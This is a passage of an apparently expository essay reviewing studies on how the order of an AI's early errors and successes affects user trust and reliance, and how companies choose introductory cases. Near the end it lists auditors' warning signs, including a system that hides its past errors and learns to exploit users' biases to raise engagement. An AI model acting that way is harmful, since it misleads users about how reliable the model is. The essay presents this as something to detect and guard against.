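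Suppose an AI fails three times and then succeeds nine times. A user who has become suspicious misreads a third of the successes as failures, so they count six failures and six successes. The AI's record is 75%, but to this user it looks like 50%. If the nine successes come first, the user starts to trust the AI and misreads one of the three later failures as a success. Now the record looks like 10 out of 12, or 83%. The gap of 33 points comes entirely from misreading, because the user weighs all 12 cases equally once they have read them. (The example assumes that the suspicion lasts through all nine successes. In Rabin and Schrag's model, the misreading would stop as soon as the successes the user had noticed drew level with the failures.)

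More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. If the AI succeeds 75% of the time and the suspicious user misreads a third of its successes as failures, they will see it succeed half the time. If they misread more than a third, they will see more failures than successes, and their distrust will tend to grow. Rabin and Schrag prove that such a person can become almost certain of the wrong hypothesis even with unlimited evidence. With milder misreading, the person eventually reaches the right conclusion.

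Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can sensibly interpret the answer in light of the student's earlier work, but would be wrong to treat the resulting mark as new evidence about the student. Similarly, an entomologist who has just seen 21 wrong labels may reasonably doubt the next one on a difficult beetle, but she would be wrong to count that doubtful label as another failure.

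An experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, which Rabin and Schrag review, shows how the same evidence can widen a disagreement. In 1983, 70 students judged a nine-year-old girl's school ability after seeing her in either a wealthy or a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group gave their estimates straight away, placing her reading at grade 4.29 if they had seen the wealthy neighbourhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. The others first watched the same video of the girl answering questions with mixed success. Their estimates were 4.67 and 3.71, so the gap grew from 0.39 to 0.96 of a grade. If people simply counted successes and failures, the gap would shrink as they saw more of the same evidence. A study of AI reliance could therefore test for biased interpretation by giving two groups different early cases and then the same later ones, to see whether their judgments stay apart or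 move further apart.

People can read evidence in a biased way only if it is open to more than one reading. Rabin and Schrag expect less of this bias when feedback is objective, as with multiple-choice answers, and they cite Gideon Keren's observation that it does not appear in simple visual perception. This fits several of the AI experiments. The entomologists had to judge for themselves whether a label was right, and they showed the clearest primacy effect. In the false-alarm experiment everyone learned the correct answer, and early errors did no more harm than late ones. The face-box task had no feedback, but people could usually see whether a box surrounded a face. The betting game fits less well, because bets hardly recovered even though people learned the truth after every case.

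Biased reading could also explain why five of the wrong-first entomologists reported falling trust. If they had merely reacted too weakly to the later successes, their trust would have stayed the same.

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, found a similar pattern with human financial advisers. Their experiment and learning model suggest that clients interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe about an adviser, which reinforces the first impression.

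Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested for confirmation bias in people using an AI. They asked 153 German property experts how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to a flat's price per square metre. One group then saw an AI's price estimates, a second also saw how many euros each feature had contributed to the estimates, and a third worked without AI. When the experts answered the original questions again, those who had seen explanations changed their answers by €299 on average, compared with about €165 in the other two groups. For each euro in the explanation, the experts who saw it moved their answers by about 47 cents if it agreed with their earlier view of whether the feature raised or lowered the price, and by 30 cents if it disagreed.

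Bauer and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to confirmation bias and say it came from beliefs the experts had held with high confidence. The figures were 45 and 15 cents for those beliefs, and 45 and 34 cents for low-confidence beliefs, where the gap was not significant. But the gaps, 30 and 11 cents, differ by 19 cents with a standard error of about 12, so the evidence that confidence mattered is weak. The asymmetry could also be partly rational, because an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices has some reason to distrust an explanation in which balconies lower them.

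Their other experiment, with 607 members of the public, shows how a prior belief can survive contrary evidence. Participants saw ten of each borrower's traits and decided whether to invest money with that borrower. At first, they gave the most weight to agreeableness. The AI's explanations showed that this trait had almost no influence on its predictions, and participants gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations. They returned to their original view once the explanations were removed. Explanations that matched their views about competitiveness and patience had a lasting effect. In both experiments, however, the prior beliefs were about flats or borrowers, not about how often the AI was right. The experiments show that people can hold on to beliefs despite an AI's explanations, but they don't show that early AI failures create beliefs that last in this way.

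### Users who stop looking

A bad start can bias a user's opinion by leading them to see fewer cases, even if they read every case correctly and weigh them all equally. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they learn little more about an option that began badly.

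An early failure can outweigh later successes when people learn whether an AI was right only by using it. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time alone and uses an AI as long as they expect it to be right at least that often. They start with an estimate of 67%, as though they had already seen the AI succeed twice and fail once. Over the next 12 cases, the AI fails once. If the failure comes first, their estimate drops to 50%, they stop using the AI, and they never see the 11 successes. If the failure comes last, their estimate ends at 87%, or 13 out of 15 counting the three assumed cases. If they saw all 12 results whether or not they used the AI, they would reach 87% in either order.

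The effect can occur without an experimenter arranging the cases. If the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, this person has about a 32% chance of eventually giving up on it, even though the AI is much better than they are. Most of that risk comes from the 20% chance that the AI gets the first case wrong. Overrating a poor AI tends to correct itself, because the person keeps using it and sees it fail. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often rather than stopping completely. A user who gives the AI one case in five after a bad start will gather evidence about it at a fifth of the rate of a user who gives it every case.

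Few of the experiments allowed this effect to occur. Everyone in the insect, false-alarm, face-box and robot-arm experiments saw every case, so it cannot explain their results. It also cannot explain the results of the betting game or Biswas and colleagues' experiment, where people saw the AI's answer and the outcome whether or not they had relied on it.

The house-search experiment is the best test, because people saw the system's suggestion only if they asked for it. But the only group that largely stopped asking never received correct advice, so its members missed no improvement. In Desai and colleagues' robot experiments, participants could take over some of the robot's work, so they would have seen less of what it did on its own.

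The bias can also favor good first impressions, which may last longer than bad ones when people have to check for errors to see them. Denrell and March assume that using something reveals how good it is, but users of the kitchen-video tool could find out only by opening the videos.

### Improvement that users cannot see

People may also want to update their opinion of an AI but be unable to tell whether its answers are right. In a study of 300 people by Pareek and colleagues, half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some items were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others were obscure animals, or shapes that the researchers had invented and named. An AI named each item, and participants said whether they thought it was right, without receiving feedback. They judged the AI's answers almost perfectly on familiar shapes, but were right only about half the time on unfamiliar shapes and animals,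 no better than guessing.

The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten cases, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. (The paper also says that the good phases contained a single mistake, which would make them 90% accurate.) Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after the bad phase, and it recovered only partly when the AI's accuracy returned, unless the AI also apologised or announced an update. People used the AI's answers on familiar items to judge it on unfamiliar ones. In the shape task, the odds of agreeing with the AI about an unfamiliar shape were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly.

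People can learn about an AI from the cases they are able to check, but if only half the cases are familiar, only half the successes count as evidence, and they may reasonably wonder whether the AI has improved on the rest. Someone who notices an early blunder on a familiar case can miss a later success on an unfamiliar one, because they can't tell it from another failure. If early cases outweigh later ones because people can't see the improvement, feedback or a credible announcement of it should remove the effect.

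Between the second and third phases, some participants read a message saying that the AI's underlying model had been updated. They later rated their trust about 0.7 points higher than people who had read no message. Trust was also higher than it had been after the first phase, even though the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start. A message in which the AI promised to do better raised trust no more than no message did, and one in which it denied making mistakes seemed to lower trust. The effect of the update message makes it more plausible that the update notice in the face-box experiment led people to start afresh.

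Pareek and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more after the first phase trusted it more after the third, even when the analysis controlled for their trust after the second. They see this as a sign of lasting impressions, but it may equally reflect stable differences in how people use a seven-point scale. The researchers kept early mistakes out of the good phases because they expected them to be especially harmful, and every group went through the phases in the same order. They therefore assumed that early errors matter more and did not test it.

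If users judged the AI by counting its successes and failures, their estimate of its accuracy would not have fully recovered, even if they knew whether every answer was right. Starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure, such a user would estimate the AI's accuracy at 75% after the first phase, 50% after the second and 59% after the third. The group without a message also recovered only partially, as one would expect from people who thought they were still using the same AI.

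### Sound learning about an AI that does not change

Someone who believes that an AI's reliability is constant should give old and new cases equal weight. As in the sales example, equal weighting can keep reliance low for a long time after an early error, but it doesn't produce a lasting primacy effect.

Believing that an AI's reliability is constant can also cause real primacy if paying attention takes effort. People who are nearly certain about something that cannot change gain little by watching further. Rabin and Schrag discuss this as a "quasi-Bayesian" form of anchoring, and distinguish it from misreading because the person ignores later evidence rather than distorting it. They point out that if processing information takes effort, a natural rule is to stop once one's belief is strong enough.

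A user might start out thinking that an AI is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or poor, meaning right 40% of the time. Each success doubles the odds that the AI is good, and each failure divides them by three. The user keeps track of the results until they are 95% sure either way. In the 20-case example, the wrong-first user sees three failures, is 96% sure that the AI is poor, and stops. The right-first user sees five successes, is 97% sure that it is good, and stops. If either had followed all 20 cases, they would have been 96% sure that it was good.

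Both users reasoned soundly. A good AI would fail on all of its first three cases less than 1% of the time if its errors fell at random. The wrong-first user is misled because the experimenter put all the errors together, which breaks the assumption of random errors that makes it safe to stop early. It is fair to call the result a bias only if users should have expected the AI to change, as they should with a product that its developer updates every few weeks.

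An older experiment suggests that a poor start can impair people's judgment even when better evidence keeps arriving. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who began with a slightly blurred one, although everyone finished with the same image. Rabin and Schrag use this to illustrate anchoring, and people who had committed to a wrong guess seem to have stopped looking for a better one.

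If people stopped paying attention early, that would explain why some wrong-first entomologists said they had never trusted the classifier, but not why others said their trust had fallen. It would also fit the finding by Biswas and colleagues that two-thirds of people's reported beliefs about an AI did not change after a new case. Response times would help separate the explanations. People who have stopped paying attention should answer faster once their opinion has settled, while people who are misreading successes may slow down to look for faults. If people stopped because they thought the AI's reliability was constant, telling a group in advance that it might change should reduce primacy.

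### Order effects in AI agents

AI agents don't get tired or bored, so they can be used to test whether order effects depend on human limits on attention. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had six language models play runs of 11 games with a scripted partner that gave wrong answers in certain games. Checking an answer cost a coin, but using a wrong one to attempt an escape could eliminate the player, so Chen measured suspicion by the share of checks aimed at the partner. Failures in games 1 and 2 caused more suspicion than failures in games 1 and 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after the adjacent failures and 24% after the separated ones, while the shares for Claude Opus 4.6 were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that simple counting cannot explain this, because the number of failures was the same and the separated pair included a more recent one. However, the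 players never learned directly that the partner had been wrong, and may have noticed adjacent failures more often. The models also differed in whether early failures did more lasting harm. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at the partner after failures in games 1 and 2, and 39% after failures in games 4 and 5. The shares were 82% and 92% for GPT-5.1, and 21% and 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both were more suspicious after the later failures. With only ten runs for each pattern of failures, these differences between models are uncertain. Tiredness cannot explain any of these results, but limited memory might, because each model carried forward only a running summary of earlier games. A summary that describes a partner as unreliable may shape how a model interprets the next game, much as a first impression may for a person.

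## In which order to show a new user the AI's strong and weak cases

Companies usually choose some of the first cases a new user sees, in a tutorial, demonstration or training session. They can begin with the AI's strengths, begin with its weaknesses, mix the two, or use a sample in which the AI fails as often as it does in ordinary work. No experiment appears to have compared all four approaches. There is better evidence that people who see the AI fail during training tend to check its later work more carefully, although mainly the kind of work on which they saw it fail.

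### Four ways to choose the first cases

The kitchen-video experiment compared showing students the AI's strengths first with showing them its weaknesses first, and neither order was clearly better. Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes, and those who saw the weaknesses first underrated the AI. Starting with failures may also drive people away before they see what the AI does well.

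Nourani and colleagues recommend showing new users both correct and incorrect outputs at the start, so that they don't see an unrepresentative few by chance. They add that novices would need someone to point out the errors and explain them. They also suggest encouraging people to read the explanations of correct outputs, because their participants tended to consult explanations mainly when they thought the system was wrong.

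Some experiments included a group that saw errors throughout the session or in the middle of it, which indirectly tests mixing strong and weak cases. In the false-alarm experiment by Freel and colleagues and in the robot-arm experiment, this avoided the low ratings that followed severe failures at the end, but it was no better than putting the failures first. In the face-box experiment, it did not affect ratings. These studies did not test whether mixing helps people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which would be the best reason to do it.

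A small random sample of an AI's cases often doesn't match its true error rate. If an AI is right 90% of the time, ten cases drawn at random will include no failures about 35% of the time. A designer can make the sample match by fixing the number of failures in advance, for instance by showing two in ten for an AI that is right 80% of the time. But people learn little from two failures about where the AI goes wrong. Showing more failures would help, though it would also make the AI look worse than it is.

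The counting model gives a rough size for this distortion. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a user starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure. After ten introductory cases and 20 ordinary ones, 16 of them right, the user estimates the AI's accuracy at 78% if the introduction contained two failures and at 69% if it contained five. The designer could remove most of the gap by telling the user the true rate and explaining that the introduction deliberately includes extra failures, so that the user can study them without counting them toward the estimate.

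Even a well-matched sample helps only if the user's later work resembles it. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues practised on well-matched cases but still followed many wrong answers once the AI became less accurate. A company that knows only the AI's average accuracy across all customers cannot promise any one customer a representative sample.

### Failures during training

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how seeing an automated aid fail before starting work affects operators. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that ran by itself but sometimes developed a fault. The aid then raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. To check the diagnosis, the students had to click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, while doing two side tasks.

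In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 students, one of whom they excluded. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

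| Measure in the test | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

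The students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely and were much more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed (80% against 18%). With about a dozen people in each group, the true difference could be considerably smaller. By the second missed fault, the gap had nearly disappeared, apparently because the other students had learned from the first. Seeing failures in training therefore helped only with the first missed fault, which matters a great deal on a spacecraft and much less in a tool where the first mistake does little harm.

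Training on missed alarms did not make people check diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment from the same laboratory in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely when it reported no fault. The researchers conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. By the same reasoning, showing new users an AI assistant inventing a reference may do little to make them check its arithmetic. This is an extrapolation, and the betting game provides evidence against it, because misleading scores on one type of question also lowered bets on the other.

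*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported a larger experiment, with 88 students. All of them had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test, and the researchers had warned them always to check the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave all the students five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final wrong one.

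Of the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, people who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others looked at 92.0%. Both groups took about equally long over each diagnosis. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the difference in checking lasted for the whole session.

At the end, 9 of the 44 people who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. An exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05, slightly weaker evidence than the published result. Most of the difference came from people who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. Six of those without an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, and none of those with one did. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two. The extra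 checking lasted, but the experiment gives little evidence that the protection against a wrong diagnosis lasted as well.

People can open the evidence and still miss what it shows. Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An introduction that only encourages people to click on the evidence would not have helped those five.

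These experiments support including failures in an introduction, but they do not measure an order effect, because one group saw more failures than the other. A user who simply counted successes and failures, regardless of order, would also be more careful after an extra failure. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, training and instructions cannot prevent people from accepting an automated aid's errors, and practice alone does not make people check enough. The Berlin results fit a weaker version of that claim, since training reduced some errors but not others.

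### When more suspicion helps

People who grow more suspicious of an AI usually reject more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice. An example with invented numbers shows when that is worth it. User A's first cases went well, and A now accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. User B's first cases went badly, and B accepts 75% and 25%. When either of them rejects an answer, they work out the problem alone. They then get it right 70% of the time if the AI was right, and 50% of the time if the AI was wrong, because the problems that defeat the AI also tend to be harder for people. Their scores are:

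A's score = accuracy × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70) + (1 − accuracy) × 0.40 × 0.50

B's score = accuracy × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) + (1 − accuracy) × 0.75 × 0.50

The table adds a selective user, who accepts as many right answers as A and as few wrong ones as B.

| Accuracy of the AI | Working alone | User A | User B | Selective user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.0% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 82.8% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
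| 90% | 68.0% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 92.4% |

A does slightly better than B with the 80% AI, but B does clearly better with the 60% AI. A accepts the AI's answers more readily, which gains 6 points over B on cases where the AI is right and loses 17.5 points on cases where it is wrong. A therefore comes out ahead only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time.

The break-even point also depends on how well people manage alone. If they could solve only 30% of the problems that the AI gets wrong, B would gain less from being suspicious, and A and B would score the same with an AI that is about 64% accurate. With the AI that is 80% accurate, B works alone on 35 cases in 100 and A on only 12, so B spends much more time and scores slightly lower.

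A designer who knows how accurate the AI is on a customer's work could in principle decide whether to encourage trust or suspicion, but that accuracy changes. A team that learned to be suspicious of an AI at 60% will be too suspicious once an update takes it to 80%, unless they start afresh, as people in the face-box experiment may have done after an announced update. Users who rely on the AI selectively do best at every accuracy, but changing the order of the first cases probably does little to make users selective. They need an introduction that shows them which kinds of case the AI gets right and which it gets wrong.

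### What people read before the first case

Users often form an opinion of an AI before they see it do anything. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested how far a short description can shape that opinion. A researcher gave 42 students from computer science courses a practice job interview by video call. Several days later, the students reviewed their answers with tips for improvement and scores from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety. They believed an AI had produced the feedback, but the researchers had produced it by hand.

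Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the model as a decision tree from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it as a deep neural network, trained on 63 million news articles and fine-tuned on interviews. The first description labelled the model "Basic" and the second labelled it "Advanced". Students had to pass a quiz on the details before continuing.

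Students with the "advanced" model gave their own answers scores closer to the AI's (p = 0.007). They also moved their scores further towards the AI's on answers they had scored before reading the description (p = 0.004). They agreed more with its tips (p = 0.031) and were more willing to apply them (p = 0.044). Their trust ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.27), nor did their willingness to use the system in future (p = 0.061). Only the first two results would remain significant after a strict correction for six measures, but those two come closest to measuring reliance as behaviour.

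Chu and colleagues suggest that the description changed reliance without changing trust. They treat willingness to apply the tips as closer to reliance and willingness to use the system as closer to trust. The p-values of 0.044 and 0.061 are too similar to support that distinction. With 21 people in each group, the study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time, so trust may have changed too.

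It is debatable whether the students were biased, as the title puts it. Someone who knows nothing else about two models can reasonably expect more from the one with the larger training set and the more experienced developer. In the counting model, a description changes the imagined successes and failures that a user starts with. If one description leads a user to start with eight successes and two failures, and another leads a user to start with four and six, their estimates begin 40 percentage points apart. If both then watch an AI that is right 70% of the time, the gap shrinks to 13 points after 20 cases and 4 points after 100.

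A description therefore matters most for tools that people use only a few times, which is why Chu and colleagues chose interview training. It also matters more when users cannot check the answers, because they have no evidence with which to correct the description. The students, for example, never learned a true score for their own anxiety. Because they all saw feedback of the same quality, the experiment cannot show whether a flattering description would soften an early failure or make it more disappointing.

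### Arranging cases to raise trust

If order and descriptions can raise reliance, a company can use them to sell a poor system. Chu and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to exaggerate a model's credentials, and that a well-known company could win acceptance over a smaller one whatever the quality of their systems. Freel and colleagues worry about order. They list six warning signs for auditors and regulators:

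- showing outputs out of sequence, so that accurate ones come last
- ending with a summary or a highly confident answer
- timing persuasive answers for the end of a session
- making factual claims without links to sources
- hiding past errors and the occasions when users overruled the system
- rewarding a system for engagement or compliance, so that it learns to exploit people's biases by itself

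The researchers offer these as hypotheses and acknowledge that many could result from well-meant design choices. Their data give limited support, because the position of a severe error made only a small difference to trust. The entomologists gave higher estimates when they saw the AI's correct answers first, which is a stronger reason for concern about how AI is introduced to users. A sales demonstration that shows only successes is a more extreme version of that order.

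Freel and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs that record a system's outputs in sequence, to make reordering visible. They also want regulators to consider how a system presents its outputs as well as where people use it. The European Union's AI Act classifies risk mainly by area of use, so an application in a low-risk area could distort trust without attracting much scrutiny. Logs would help with a system already in use but would not expose a selective demonstration, because the seller chose the cases before the customer's log began. A buyer can guard against that by supplying the test cases, or by asking for a random sample and the rule used to draw it.

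A good test of whether an order of cases is manipulative is whether it moves new users away from the reliance that the AI's record warrants, and whether it would still work if they knew how the company chose the cases. Influence alone is not enough to make it manipulative, because some cases have to come first and any order may influence people a little. An introduction with extra failures passes the test if the company says that they are extra and gives the true error rate. One that puts the successes first to win customers fails, because it works only as long as users think those cases are typical.

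The same test applies to lowering trust. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, user B's suspicion leads to nearly 4 fewer correct answers per 100 than user A gets. An employer would also be misleading staff if it staged failures to make them wary of a system that good and let them believe the failures were typical.
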